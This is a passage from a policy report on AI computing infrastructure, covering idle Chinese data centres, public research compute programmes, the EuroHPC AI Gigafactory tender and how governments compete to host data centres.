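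Reuters also reviewed government procurement documents. State investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024, with another 12.4 billion by July 2025, most of it in Xinjiang in the far west. Cancellations rose from 11 projects in 2023 to more than 100 in the following 18 months. The investment figures probably leave out a lot of spending, since a single agreement that Pan describes, for a data centre in the coal-mining city of Jixi, was worth 14 billion yuan.

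These are the main published figures on use:

| Figure | Date | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% in use | 2024 | Ordinary processors in privately held servers | State Information Centre, a government body, in Pan |
| Up to 80% idle | Capacity built by end of 2024 | New AI data centres | Chinese local media, through MIT Technology Review and TechRadar; not official |
| 20–30% in use | July 2025 | Data centres from the building boom | Four sources of Reuters, in Malay Mail; not official |
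| Above 80% in use | January 2023 to 2025 | One centre in Ningbo, on the east coast | CAICT, a government institute |
| 71.4% in use | Mid-2026 | All computing facilities in China | Industry ministry, in Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) |

The lowest figure is almost no use for judging AI capacity, because it covers ordinary processors. The estimates of 20 to 30 percent in use and up to 80 percent idle agree, but both come from sources outsiders can't identify, and they may originate in the same talk within the industry. The ministry's figure is official and the most recent, but it has no stated method and covers every kind of computing facility.

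The official and unofficial figures could both be right. If the troubled local centres made up a fifth of national capacity and ran at 25 percent, the rest would need to run at 83 percent for the average to be 71.4 percent. CAICT gives some support to this explanation. It reports that use varies widely between AI centres and says that those led by local governments and state-owned companies in particular need to improve.

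### Why the idle chips could not take the waiting work

The size of the centres is part of the explanation. According to CAICT, training a large general-purpose model from scratch takes a cluster of about 10,000 chips with at least one exaFLOPS of capacity (a billion billion calculations a second). Many local centres have about a tenth of that, enough to adapt a smaller model to one industry or to run a finished one. Ten of these centres nominally have enough capacity for the larger job, but they can't do it together without very fast links. China Unicom has tried such links over 300 kilometres and reported at least 95 percent of the performance of a single cluster. The company was reporting on its own trial, and its equipment was far better matched than that of ten unrelated local centres would be.

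Pan reports that after the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, Chinese officials quietly told many government-backed projects to prefer domestic ones. Chips from different Chinese makers are difficult to join into large clusters, and some run only certain models. A company that had written its software for Nvidia's chips would have had to adapt it before running it at a local centre with Chinese chips.

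Distance matters more for some uses than for others. A signal needs roughly 30 milliseconds to cross 3,000 kilometres of fibre and return. CAICT puts the usual limit at about 50 milliseconds for text conversation and about 200 for generating images, so a remote site could serve image generation more easily. Training can tolerate even longer delays between the user and the site. But The Strategist describes western regions with too little fibre, too few skilled workers and hardly any local customers, and reports that Guizhou, one of the programme's showcases, has never made a profit from its data centres.

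Inner Mongolia has done better. Electricity for computing centres there costs about 0.33 yuan per kilowatt-hour, less than half the price around Beijing and Shanghai, according to Global Times' *Inner Mongolia accelerates computing power network construction to boost AI, digital economy*. Parts of the region are also close enough to Beijing for a delay of 5 milliseconds or less. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that 20 of the country's 30 leading private computing companies had set up there by mid-2026. The national programme's choice of sites with cheap power therefore worked in at least one place, but it worked less well where sites had few other advantages.

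### Controls on building, and a market for spare compute

Beijing first tried to limit the building of data centres according to how full existing ones were. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, a central government action plan of July 2024, set a national target for equipment to fill at least 60 percent of rack space by the end of 2025. Cities whose established data centres were less than 50 percent full by the same measure were, in principle, not to plan new large ones. The Strategist compares the 60 percent target with reports of 20 to 30 percent utilisation, but a centre could meet the target with racks full of idle machines.

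The state planning commission went further in 2025, when it began a national assessment, tightened checks on projects planned after 20 March and barred local governments from taking part in small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that new projects would have to show a purchase agreement for their computing power and a minimum rate of use. This is a better test than whether racks are full, because it requires a customer before construction starts. Local incentives continued, however. In June 2025 Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, offered companies up to 2 million yuan for each new computing or scheduling project. It also subsidised the users of approved public platforms, which at least addresses demand.

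The industry ministry and the three state telecoms companies began work on a network to sell spare computing capacity that had already been built. A customer would state how much computing power it needed, and the network would find it regardless of which chips supplied it. In 2025, the goal was to have standard connections between public computing centres nationwide by 2028.

In April 2026 a top-level decision made China's computing network one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water and electricity. By September it had 17 approved regional nodes and a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users and over 200 providers, Xinhua reports. The number of registered users doesn't measure computing hours sold, and the network can direct less computing than these figures suggest. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* reports that the national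 trial platform monitored 1,129 facilities and could schedule 110 exaFLOPS. China's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was 1,590 exaFLOPS. If both figures count the same kind of compute, the platform could schedule about 7 percent of that capacity.

According to CAICT, a city platform for trading computing in Wuxi, near Shanghai, had brought together 20 centres with 3,555 petaFLOPS, or several thousand H100s' worth. It had served 17 companies and sold computing worth 24 million yuan, or a little over 3 million dollars. The platform had not yet become a major outlet for spare capacity, though the centres may sell much more computing directly to customers.

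A marketplace of this kind helps companies find unshared capacity. It can show a company in Shanghai that suitable chips in Xinjiang are free tonight, but it can't turn a hundred older chips into a training cluster. Chongqing's draft plan for 2025 to 2027, *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案*, would nevertheless have the city schedule 110,000 petaFLOPS by 2027, some of it from Xinjiang. That is as much as the national platform could direct at the end of 2025.

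### A glut and a shortage in 2026

Demand grew in the meantime. Global Times reports from official figures that China's daily use of tokens (the small pieces of text or other data that models process) passed 140 trillion by the end of March 2026, more than 1,000 times the early 2024 level. AI computing capacity rose 177 percent in the year to June 2026.

Prices also rose. Alibaba's cloud business announced increases of 5 to 34 percent from 18 April, with the largest on services that use AI chips, according to TechRadar's *Alibaba Cloud bumps prices by up to 34% due to AI demand*. Toyo Keizai's *中国のクラウド大手がAI利用料を相次ぎ値上げ･有料化* (2026) reports that Baidu raised its prices by similar amounts and Tencent ended free trials of several models. The increases partly reflect higher prices for memory and other components, not just scarcity. But they would have been hard to impose if customers could have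 moved their work to the empty centres.

Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, reports that China was short of advanced computing capacity while some low- and mid-tier capacity went unused. She names incompatible software, poor coordination between supply and demand, and weak scheduling as causes. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, also found overbuilding and high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, tracks more than 1,000 Chinese data centres and sells the data. They warn that outside estimates of the country's total capacity differ by a factor of 15, which is a reason for caution about any national vacancy rate.

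People in the industry said much the same in November. Zheng said that supply and demand were mismatched by chip type, time and place, and that power is cheap where customers are scarce. He also said that prices do not vary by time of day, so users have no reason to move flexible work into idle hours. A Tencent executive at the same event said that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells computing services, so his estimate is less persuasive than the independent accounts of a mismatch from several observers.

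### Public programmes for researchers and small firms

Publicly funded programmes in other countries are much smaller, and they are usually criticised for providing too little computing capacity. The NAIRR pilot in the United States has roughly 5,000 H100s. It has 26 corporate and non-profit partners, according to Nagar and Eaves, and researchers do not pay commercial rates. Other US schemes serve overlapping groups of users. The National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme and the Department of Energy's INCITE programme both allocate time on large computers, and Empire AI is a consortium of universities in New York.

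Separate schemes can share the same machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory supplies computing to both NAIRR and INCITE, so adding their capacities together could count some of it twice. The waste is more likely to be administrative, with researchers applying several times and several panels reviewing their proposals.

The UK's AI Research Resource owns more of the computing capacity it offers. Its main machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, and a smaller one in Cambridge has about 1,000 Intel chips. The resource is roughly as large as NAIRR's pilot, though the UK has a fifth of the US population. Academic researchers use the machines free of charge. The government has promised to expand the resource twentyfold by 2030.

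India's government subsidises time on chips owned by private providers. Its IndiaAI Mission set out in 2024 to make 10,000 chips available and had signed up about 38,000 by late 2025. Users pay an average of about 65 rupees an hour per chip, or less than a dollar. If subsidised users do not take the chips, the provider can look for other customers, so weak demand would cost the state less than an empty public data centre would. But the subsidy may go to firms that would have paid the full price.

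Canada's sovereign compute strategy of December 2024 started with a budget of 2 billion Canadian dollars, with up to 1 billion for public supercomputing, up to 700 million to encourage private data centres, and up to 300 million to help smaller firms buy computing time. The supercomputing money pays for capacity that opens years later, when its users may need different chips, while spending from the fund for smaller firms can change with demand each year.

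Judging whether these countries have built too much or too little requires knowing how many chip-hours applicants requested, how many they received, and what share of the awarded hours they used. Capacity and price alone are not enough. The possible waste is limited, because even if the whole NAIRR pilot duplicated machines elsewhere, it would involve far fewer chips than a single large commercial site.

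### Chips that wait for power

American companies face a different mismatch, in which chips arrive before the power to run them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in an interview in autumn 2025 that the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with power. The chips were the right kind, and customers wanted them.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate the cost of such delays with a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre in the United States, worth about 10 billion dollars over its life. A year's delay costs 543 million dollars, more than a doubling of the electricity price would. This is far less than a year's revenue, which would be almost 200 million dollars a month at full capacity, because a late start postpones most of the revenue instead of cancelling it. Chips also usually arrive near the end of construction, which limits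 how much money sits idle.

A company that already has the chips loses more than the model implies, because its chips age in the warehouse while competitors install newer ones. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors expect more companies to end up in this position as they sign longer contracts with fixed delivery dates.

China has nearly the opposite problem. Its builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under 12 months and seldom lack power, according to Everlyn and colleagues, but export restrictions limit their supply of chips. A planner who cared only about keeping capacity in use would send some American chips to Chinese buildings. The US government forbids this in order to keep advanced computing from a rival. It has accepted that part of the mismatch for the sake of security, and better coordination between builders would not remove it.

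### Is spare capacity sensible while demand grows?

The best defence of the empty centres is that they were built ahead of demand. Sixth Tone compares them with the fibre-optic cable that American companies laid during the internet boom of the late 1990s. Much of that cable sat unused for years but later carried the modern internet. If demand grew as fast as China's AI capacity did in the year to June 2026, a centre that is a quarter full would fill up in about 16 months.

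A builder who is unsure of demand should also expect some idle chips. If a chip-hour costs *c* whether or not anyone uses it, and is worth *v* when someone does, another chip is worth buying as long as

probability that someone needs it ≥ *c* / *v*

If a chip costs 1 dollar and would produce 3 dollars of value if it were always busy, the last chip added needs to be busy only a third of the time to cover its cost. If a local government pays half the cost, the builder will add chips until the last one is busy only a sixth of the time. Idle chips may therefore come from a sound bet on growth or from a subsidy that covers part of the cost, and the rate of use can't distinguish the two without information about who paid.

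The comparison with fibre fits buildings, cooling systems and grid connections better than it fits chips. They can outlast several generations of chips, and a company short of power would gladly take over an empty site that has them. Chips lose value quickly, and waiting for demand doesn't help if the demand is for something else. Token use in China grew a thousandfold in just over two years, yet some of the older capacity was still underused in July 2026, so bad timing can't be the whole explanation for those chips.

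### How much was duplication?

If 71.4 percent of China's computing capacity was in use in mid-2026, as the ministry reports, then duplication, mismatch and deliberate reserves together accounted for less than 29 percent. This limit is rough because the ministry does not explain how it measures use. A reserve large enough for normal peaks could take up much of the unused share. The serious waste must therefore lie in particular centres and types of chip, which agrees with what CAICT and Liang report.

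Within that remainder, the evidence is strongest for mismatch, because several observers with different interests found idle capacity and unmet demand at the same time. Duplication is plausible where neighbouring governments built similar small centres for the same expected state customers, and CAICT urges local governments to avoid it, but nobody has yet shown that one larger centre could have served those customers for less. The evidence of shortage is good for advanced chips in China and powered buildings in the United States, but for public research programmes it rests mainly on their small size.

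## How do European states plan and buy compute together?

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, a public body in Luxembourg, is Europe's main arrangement for jointly buying large computers. Its members are the EU and more than 30 countries, including some outside the EU. It began in 2018 with supercomputers for scientists, and in 2024 it added AI Factories, which also serve companies. In July 2026 it invited companies to build AI gigafactories, each at least three times as powerful as EuroHPC's most powerful machine. EuroHPC owns or part-owns its supercomputers, but it would only be a customer of the gigafactories.

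### How the states share a supercomputer

EuroHPC's Governing Board takes the main decisions. The European Commission votes for the EU and holds half the votes, and the participating states share the other half, so neither side can approve a project alone. Industry associations are also members of EuroHPC, but they advise the board without voting.

A state that wants to host a supercomputer puts forward a computing centre, alone or with other states that will share the cost. Independent experts assess the applications, and EuroHPC's board chooses among them. EuroHPC then signs a hosting agreement with the centre and buys the machine. For the Dutch AI Factory, for example, it advertised in TED, the EU's procurement journal, for a company to supply, install and maintain the supercomputer.

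The EU pays up to half the cost of the largest machines, and the host state and its partners pay the rest. They divide computing time in the same proportions. If the EU puts 200 million euros into a machine that costs 400 million, it receives half the hours and opens them to applicants from all the participating states. The host hands out the other half under its own rules. When several states fund one machine, as 11 did with LUMI in Finland, they divide the host's half according to what each has paid.

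These rules reduce the cost-sharing problem that Besley and Coate described, in which a host asks for too much because others pay most of the bill. A EuroHPC host and its partners pay at least half the bill, but they still have some reason to ask for a bigger machine than Europe needs, because the host also gains jobs and expertise.

Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for the EU's share through regular access calls. An applicant chooses a machine, describes the project and says how many hours it needs. The host centre checks that the software will run there, and outside experts judge the project's merit.

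The machines are powerful by the standards of public research. JUPITER, in Germany, came fifth in the November 2026 world ranking, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). A second machine of the same class, Alice Recoque in France, is due in 2027. But JUPITER has only about 24,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2 percent of what Epoch AI projected for Colossus 2.

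### The AI Factories

An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help start-ups and smaller companies use it. EuroHPC chose the first seven in December 2024 and twelve more in 2025. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) counts 19 AI Factories and 13 "antennas".

An antenna gives a country its own support centre and remote access to an AI Factory's supercomputer elsewhere, so the country doesn't have to buy one. The EU pays up to half the cost of each antenna, capped at 5 million euros, and has set aside 70 million euros for the scheme (EuroHPC JU, 2025). An antenna suits a country with too few users to fill its own machine. It resembles the earlier two-state model's recommendation that a small country use and contribute to a larger neighbour's facility.

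Judging whether 19 AI Factories are too many or too few would take figures on requests and use, not just a count of sites. The EU's auditors similarly criticised its AI policy as a whole in May 2024, citing weak coordination between measures, poor monitoring of funded projects and a lack of investment with clear, measurable goals, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. That audit came before the first AI Factories, so it describes problems that EuroHPC had to overcome rather than how the AI Factories have performed.

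### The gigafactory tender

Eighteen member states have agreed to buy computing time from the gigafactories jointly with EuroHPC, and ten of them hope to host one. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France and Poland as candidates for up to four medium-sized sites, and Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain for up to three large ones. The other eight states (Croatia, Estonia, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia and Sweden) are contributors. Because there will be at most seven sites, at least three of the ten candidates will not host one unless some share a project.

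Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), companies, investors and public bodies form a consortium and submit one plan covering two phases. EuroHPC ranks the plans and signs a framework contract of six and a half years with each winner. The winner has up to 18 months to open the site. Public payments for computing time begin on the opening date and run for five years. If more EU money becomes available, the consortium has 12 months to expand the site to full size.

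Each host state commits money only to a site on its own territory, and EuroHPC JU wanted those commitments before the call opened so that bidders would know what to expect. A state whose site isn't chosen owes nothing, though it may buy time at another country's site on the same terms. Member states are supposed to have no part in evaluating the bids, because EU state-aid law restricts subsidies that a national government decides to give. This rule is a little awkward, since the same states together hold half the votes on the board that makes the final choice.

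Spain's government belongs to the Spanish consortium, with the government of Catalonia, Banco Santander, the builder ACS, Telefónica and the software company Multiverse Computing, according to Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026). If the bid wins, Spain will both sell and buy the same computing time. It will then have less reason to insist on a low price, which is why central evaluation matters here.

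To compare bids that use different chips, EuroHPC converts each chip into H100-equivalents with a formula that takes memory into account as well as raw speed. For each number format, a chip's score is

*P* = 1 / [1/(*I* × *B*/*f*) + 1/*C*]

where *C* is its computing speed, *B* is the speed of its memory, and *I* is the number of operations it performs on each byte it fetches. The factor *f*, fixed at 0.001, allows for data that the chip reuses instead of fetching again. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and fetch 3.35 trillion bytes. With *I* at 0.25, it scores about 454 trillion. Doubling the speed of its memory would raise the score by 37 percent, although its peak computing speed would be the same. EuroHPC then takes a weighted average over the formats. This is a better guide to how many users a site could serve than peak speed alone, but it is still a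 calculation from specifications and not a test on real models.

EuroHPC also wants to keep the sites beyond the reach of foreign law. European owners must control the consortium's lead member, the core systems must run in the EU under qualified local staff, and operating data must stay there. Companies from many other countries, including the United States, may join a consortium. A large customer, such as an American cloud company, may rent part of a site and run its own services there without meeting the same conditions, although EuroHPC requires that the customer's users be screened too.

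That exception worries some European firms. In March 2026, KI Bundesverband (2026), the German AI industry association, asked EuroHPC to exclude any consortium in which non-European cloud giants hold a dominant position. The rule on the lead member meets part of this demand. But a European-owned site could still depend on one American tenant for most of its income, which would give that tenant a good deal of influence over it.

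The EU cannot yet make the chips for its AI gigafactories and plans to buy them abroad, the Commission's technology chief Henna Virkkunen told Orru (2025) in *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. The tender therefore gives Europe strong control over where its compute is and who operates it, but postpones dealing with its dependence on American chip vendors. EuroHPC encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase if those chips are good enough by then.

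### What the money adds up to

The table gives EuroHPC's minimum sizes and the EU's maximum payments. Host states must at least match what the EU pays.

| | Medium sites | Large sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Phase one: H100-equivalents per site | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 in total |
| Phase one: EU money per site | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion in total |
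| Phase two: H100-equivalents per site | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 in total |
| Phase two: further EU money per site | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion in total |

The EU could spend up to 5 billion euros, but only the first billion is available under its current budget. The other 4 billion depends on the budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed on. With matching national money, public spending would reach 10 billion euros, and the Commission hopes for at least 20 billion from private investors. Open Future, a digital policy think tank, points out in *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) that industry would pay for most of the programme. So far, about 2 billion euros of public money is firm, or 7 percent of the 30 billion headline figure.

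The EU will also pay no more than 17 percent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment in each phase. A large site would have to spend almost 5.9 billion euros on equipment to receive the full billion from the EU, but EuroHPC estimates the total cost of a gigafactory at 4 to 5 billion or more. A site with a total cost of 5 billion could receive at most 850 million from the EU, even if it spent all of that 5 billion on equipment.

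The public buyers' share of the computing time depends on the price. If a managed H100-equivalent costs 2 euros an hour, the 2 billion euros of firm money would buy a billion hours over five years, about 10 percent of what seven minimum-sized sites could supply. A billion hours is equivalent to running 23,000 chips continuously for those five years, roughly the capacity of another JUPITER.

EuroHPC wants its purchases to reassure private investors, but it also asks bidders for exceptional discounts in return for a large, long-term order. These aims conflict because a lower price gives European researchers and public bodies more computing time but leaves the site with less revenue per hour to cover its costs.

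### Moving deadlines

In February 2025 the Commission announced a fund of 20 billion euros for up to five gigafactories and planned to open the tender that December. It postponed the opening to early 2026 because officials were still working on the legal framework. The tender finally opened on 30 July 2026, with up to seven sites and half the public money, according to *Sliby vs. realita* from the Czech news site Lupa.cz.

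The delay also made it harder for governments to fund their share. They could use money left over from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only until August 2026, as Council of the EU (2025) noted during the revision of EuroHPC's rules. The July tender left them a month to do so, instead of the half year they would have had with a February tender.

Bids were originally due on 12 November. Three weeks before that deadline, nobody had submitted a bid, and the Commission moved the date to 3 December. On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium-sized sites again, to 4 February 2027. El Derecho, a Spanish legal publication, later reported a new deadline of 30 December for the large sites. On 24 November EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) still gave 3 December for the large sites, so the later date comes from press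 reports.

The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies had lost interest, because bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment and these had to plan a project costing billions. The reasons for the later extensions are more informative. EuroHPC postponed the medium-sized sites so that member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money, which means governments caused at least some of that delay. The large sites got more time so that bidders could prepare their offers, which fits better with doubts among companies.

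Jan Kavalírek, a representative of České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company that wants to build a medium-sized site near Prague, told Lupa.cz that another unexpected postponement did not look very professional and that a project of this kind needs predictable rules. The company is already building a data centre there and will open it even if its bid fails, according to e15's *Evropský sen o AI gigatovárnách vázne na papírování*. It is therefore unclear how much new capacity public money would add. At the Czech site, it might pay for a larger facility, or it might mainly buy public users a place in one that would exist anyway.

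Delays make sites smaller relative to the market, even if every site eventually opens, because the minimum sizes are fixed while the market grows. If the computing power of new chips keeps growing about 2.5 times a year, a site that opens a year late with the same number of H100-equivalents will be only 40 percent as large, relative to the chips then on sale, as it would have been if it had opened on time.

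### Are the bidders' objections sound?

By late November, some of the companies involved had begun to question the business model. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relayed complaints that three unnamed participants had made to a news outlet called Reporter. The participants had an obvious interest in better terms, but they also knew more than most outsiders about what customers would pay for.

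Their main complaint was that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. This is plausible, since many businesses can adapt an existing model or pay to use one, and few European developers train large models from scratch. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* counts 77 expressions of interest from 2025, but these do little to answer the objection because they were non-binding and came from would-be builders rather than customers.

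The Commission's best answer is that the state can be the first large customer. Lenders hesitate to finance a site until customers have signed contracts, which customers hesitate to do before the site exists. A five-year public order helps with both problems and gives public bodies computing power they can use. Virkkunen calls access to computing power on this scale a strategic necessity. The Commission expects the gigafactories and the AI Factories together to more than double the EU's AI computing capacity (Quartz, 2026).

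China's experience supports the Commission's plan in one respect, because EuroHPC offers from the start the kind of purchase agreement that China began to require only after its building boom. EuroHPC also pays only once a site opens, so public money won't go to an unfinished building. But China's experience also counts against the plan, because private customers must still fill the rest of the capacity if the firm order covers only about a tenth of it. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (Open Future, 2026) describes the public money as guaranteed demand, but it guarantees demand only for the capacity the public buys.

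Some private demand exists. České Radiokomunikace has agreements with the German company Polarise and with Multiverse Computing, which is also in the Spanish consortium. Together, these two customers want to use tens of megawatts. EuroHPC expects a medium-sized site to need 15 to 30 megawatts in its first phase, so they might use most or all of that capacity. The full-sized site would need about 120 megawatts, so thin demand is a more serious objection to the second phase than to the first.

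Of the computing time that public bodies buy, EuroHPC assigns half at medium-sized sites, and 60 percent at large ones, to development platforms and direct access to the machines. The rest goes to ready-made AI services. EuroHPC may vary this split by up to 10 percent in the first contract and change it freely in later ones. A consortium can sell its remaining capacity in any mix it likes. Bidders put current demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent inference, and objected to what they saw as a compulsory 50–50 split between the two. Their complaint is mostly mistaken, because the development platforms can run inference as well as training and the rule covers only publicly bought time.

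The bidders would have a better case if they objected to the size of the sites. At full size, every gigafactory must have at least 75,000 H100-equivalents in one place. Training a very large model may need that, but inference does not. If most customers want inference, the minimum size makes consortia pay for fast chip-to-chip links that few customers need.

EuroHPC calculates its 17 percent limit on the cost of chips, storage, networks, racks, equipment cooling, software and the fibre link to an internet exchange. It excludes the building, site preparation, electricity and staff, so the bidders are partly right that the subsidy covers only the chips. If a large site costs 5 billion euros to build, of which 3.5 billion is eligible equipment, the EU and the host state could together pay about 1.2 billion. That is 24 percent of the construction cost, rather than the 34 percent that the Commission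 advertises.

The way EuroHPC pays weakens the support further. Before the tender opened, EuroHPC had planned to let bidders choose between an upfront contribution to the equipment and payment for computing time, but it kept only the second option. A consortium must therefore raise the whole construction cost itself. If it borrows at 8 percent, a public order of 200 million euros, paid in equal instalments at the end of each of the first five years, is worth about 160 million euros on the day the site opens.

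The strongest objection seems to be that the second phase is uncertain. A consortium has to present a binding plan for the full-sized site now, although the EU has promised money only for the smaller one. It must also offer computing time in the second phase at no more than its original price per unit of performance, so it bears the risk that equipment prices will rise, as they did for Chinese cloud companies in 2026.

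The risk is limited because EuroHPC's deadline for the expansion starts only when the money is available. The first phase is also better supported than the programme as a whole, since public payments could equal up to 34 percent of its equipment cost. A cautious consortium could build the first phase and wait, but it would still need to secure enough land and power for a site two and a half or three times the size, and it might never use the extra. The Commission cannot remove this uncertainty by itself because EU budget rules bar it from promising money from a budget that does not yet exist.

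### French soil or four countries

Governments can favor their own territory even within a joint purchase. On the day the tender opened, France promised to order 100 million euros' worth of computing capacity from whichever project EuroHPC selects "on French soil". The capacity would serve French public administrations, including research bodies and hospitals. The sum equals what a host must contribute to the first phase of a medium-sized site.

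The French position is less nationalistic than it looks, because EuroHPC asks every host state to pay for the site on its own territory, and France has simply said publicly that it will do so. France also plans to look for European partners who could invest more. It cannot insist on a purely French project, because EuroHPC believes this would give France so much control over the choice of consortium that its payment could count as state aid. A site in France that is part of a larger cross-border project would also qualify.

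But such pledges lapse if the state's own bidders lose. If the French bid fails, 100 million euros of expected public demand will disappear unless the government buys computing time from another country. All ten would-be hosts face the same risk, and at least three of them will probably have no full-sized site.

Nokia, Nscale, Skeleton, Telia and Verda have formed a consortium called AI Gigafactory Northern (Lasi.lv, *Valmiera varētu kļūt par vienu no Ziemeļeiropas mākslīgā intelekta infrastruktūras centriem*). They plan linked sites in Oulu in Finland, the Tallinn region of Estonia, Valmiera in Latvia and a location in Sweden not yet chosen. The Latvian site would be smaller than a full gigafactory.

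EuroHPC's rules allow a project to span several sites if at least one reaches full size and the smaller ones support it, for example by providing a backup or taking over some of its work. The EU divides its money in proportion to the number of chips at each site. Suppose the Finnish site opened with 25,000 H100-equivalents and the other three with 2,500 each. Finland's site would receive about 77 million of the EU's 100 million euros, and each of the others just under 8 million. Latvia could match its share with less than 8 million euros of its own and gain a stake in a project it could not have financed alone. A former Latvian economy minister has estimated that the project would bring his country 90 million euros of investment and 350 jobs.

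The extra sites put the consortium at a disadvantage when EuroHPC scores the size of its bid. Only chips at full-sized sites count, so the Latvian chips would add nothing. The consortium can make up for this in its impact score, because EuroHPC may give high marks to a project that strengthens several national economies. That creates some temptation to add small sites just to raise the score.

The benefit to users depends on how well the sites work together. Oulu and Valmiera are more than 800 kilometres apart, much farther than the 300 kilometres in China Unicom's trial, so a single large training job would probably have to stay in Finland. Moving a complete job from one site to another is much easier than splitting it between them. If a Latvian hospital or start-up can send its work to Oulu when Valmiera is full, the four countries save by sharing a reserve. They would lose most of that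 saving if national rules kept each country's share of the time at its own site.

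## How does competition to host the labs' data centres affect neighbours?

Labs and cloud companies choose the sites of most frontier data centres without a public tender like EuroHPC's. They want sites where they can start running their chips soon, and governments compete to provide them. The winning government gains investment, tax revenue and perhaps some influence over the site. But the data centre may also use electricity, water and equipment that people elsewhere need, and the host government has little reason to consider those people's losses.

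### What a good site is worth to its owner

Computing equipment makes up 70 to 80 percent of the cost of building an AI data centre and sells for similar prices everywhere, so cheap land and labour save a company relatively little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built their financial model to find out what matters more. In their example, a cloud company uses its own cash to build a 100-megawatt site with Nvidia's GB200 chips. The largest sites of early 2026 were about ten times that size.

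The model covers Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the UK and the United States. Its inputs are the costs of construction, equipment, electricity and staff, each country's taxes, and the site's opening date and revenue. In the model, a chip-hour sells for 10 dollars at first and for less each year as newer chips appear. Customers use 70 percent of the hours, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model adds twelve years of cash flow to the site's estimated value at the end of that period, discounting future money at about 6 percent a year. Each result is the average of two cases, one in which the owner waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs the site on its own gas generators until the connection is ready.

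These changes would reduce the 10-billion-dollar value of an American site:

| Change | Loss (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Doubled electricity prices | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | 338 |
| A 20 percent tariff on servers, with buyers paying 60 percent of it | 172 |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | 60 |

A state that takes six months longer than its rival to connect a site would have to offer more than a typical tax break to make up for the delay. Electricity usually costs less than a tenth of what the site earns, so its price matters less than it might seem to.

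The UAE ranks first among the ten countries, followed by the United States, Finland, Canada and India. Germany ranks last. The order mostly follows how quickly projects start operating. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK and 42 in Germany. Another year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, while finishing nine months sooner would put it first.

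The ranking leaves out the war between the United States and Iran, during which Iran struck Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and his co-authors also tested a long-war scenario, with a year's delay, higher construction costs and annual insurance at 1 percent of the investment. In that scenario, the UAE fell to sixth place, 7.8 percent behind the United States.

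The study describes all its conclusions as tentative. Outside the United States, the timelines rest on few projects, and the estimate for grid-connected sites in India relies mainly on two projects that belong to the same company. The model also assumes that a chip-hour earns the same in every country. In the study's check of cloud prices, most countries fell within a 10 percent band, but South Korea's prices were 23 percent higher. This is a serious problem for the ranking because a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to a site's value, so a price difference of about 2 percent could cancel the UAE's 3.5 percent advantage over the United States. The comparison between delays and other costs at a single American site is more reliable, though it still depends on the assumed revenue.

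The model also counts only the owner's gains and losses. If a company opens a data centre a year earlier by taking another user's place in the grid queue, the model counts the $543 million gain but not the other user's loss.

### What governments offer

Governments try to attract data centres with speed, money or both. France has twelve sites that already have land permits and four others near power stations, where it promises an almost immediate grid connection. The UK's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity and faster planning decisions, and are meant to bring grid connections forward by up to five years. India has announced a twenty-year tax holiday for foreign operators that serve customers worldwide. It could save a 100-megawatt site more than half a billion dollars, about as much as the site would gain by opening a year earlier.

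Phillips-Robins and colleagues would rather governments offer data centres a shorter wait than public money, since those that can get power are profitable enough without it. In return, a government can ask for new power generation, for example, or a promise to use less electricity during shortages. Australia does this by giving priority to projects that fund renewable energy and share benefits with local communities.

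### Who owns the chips and who may use them

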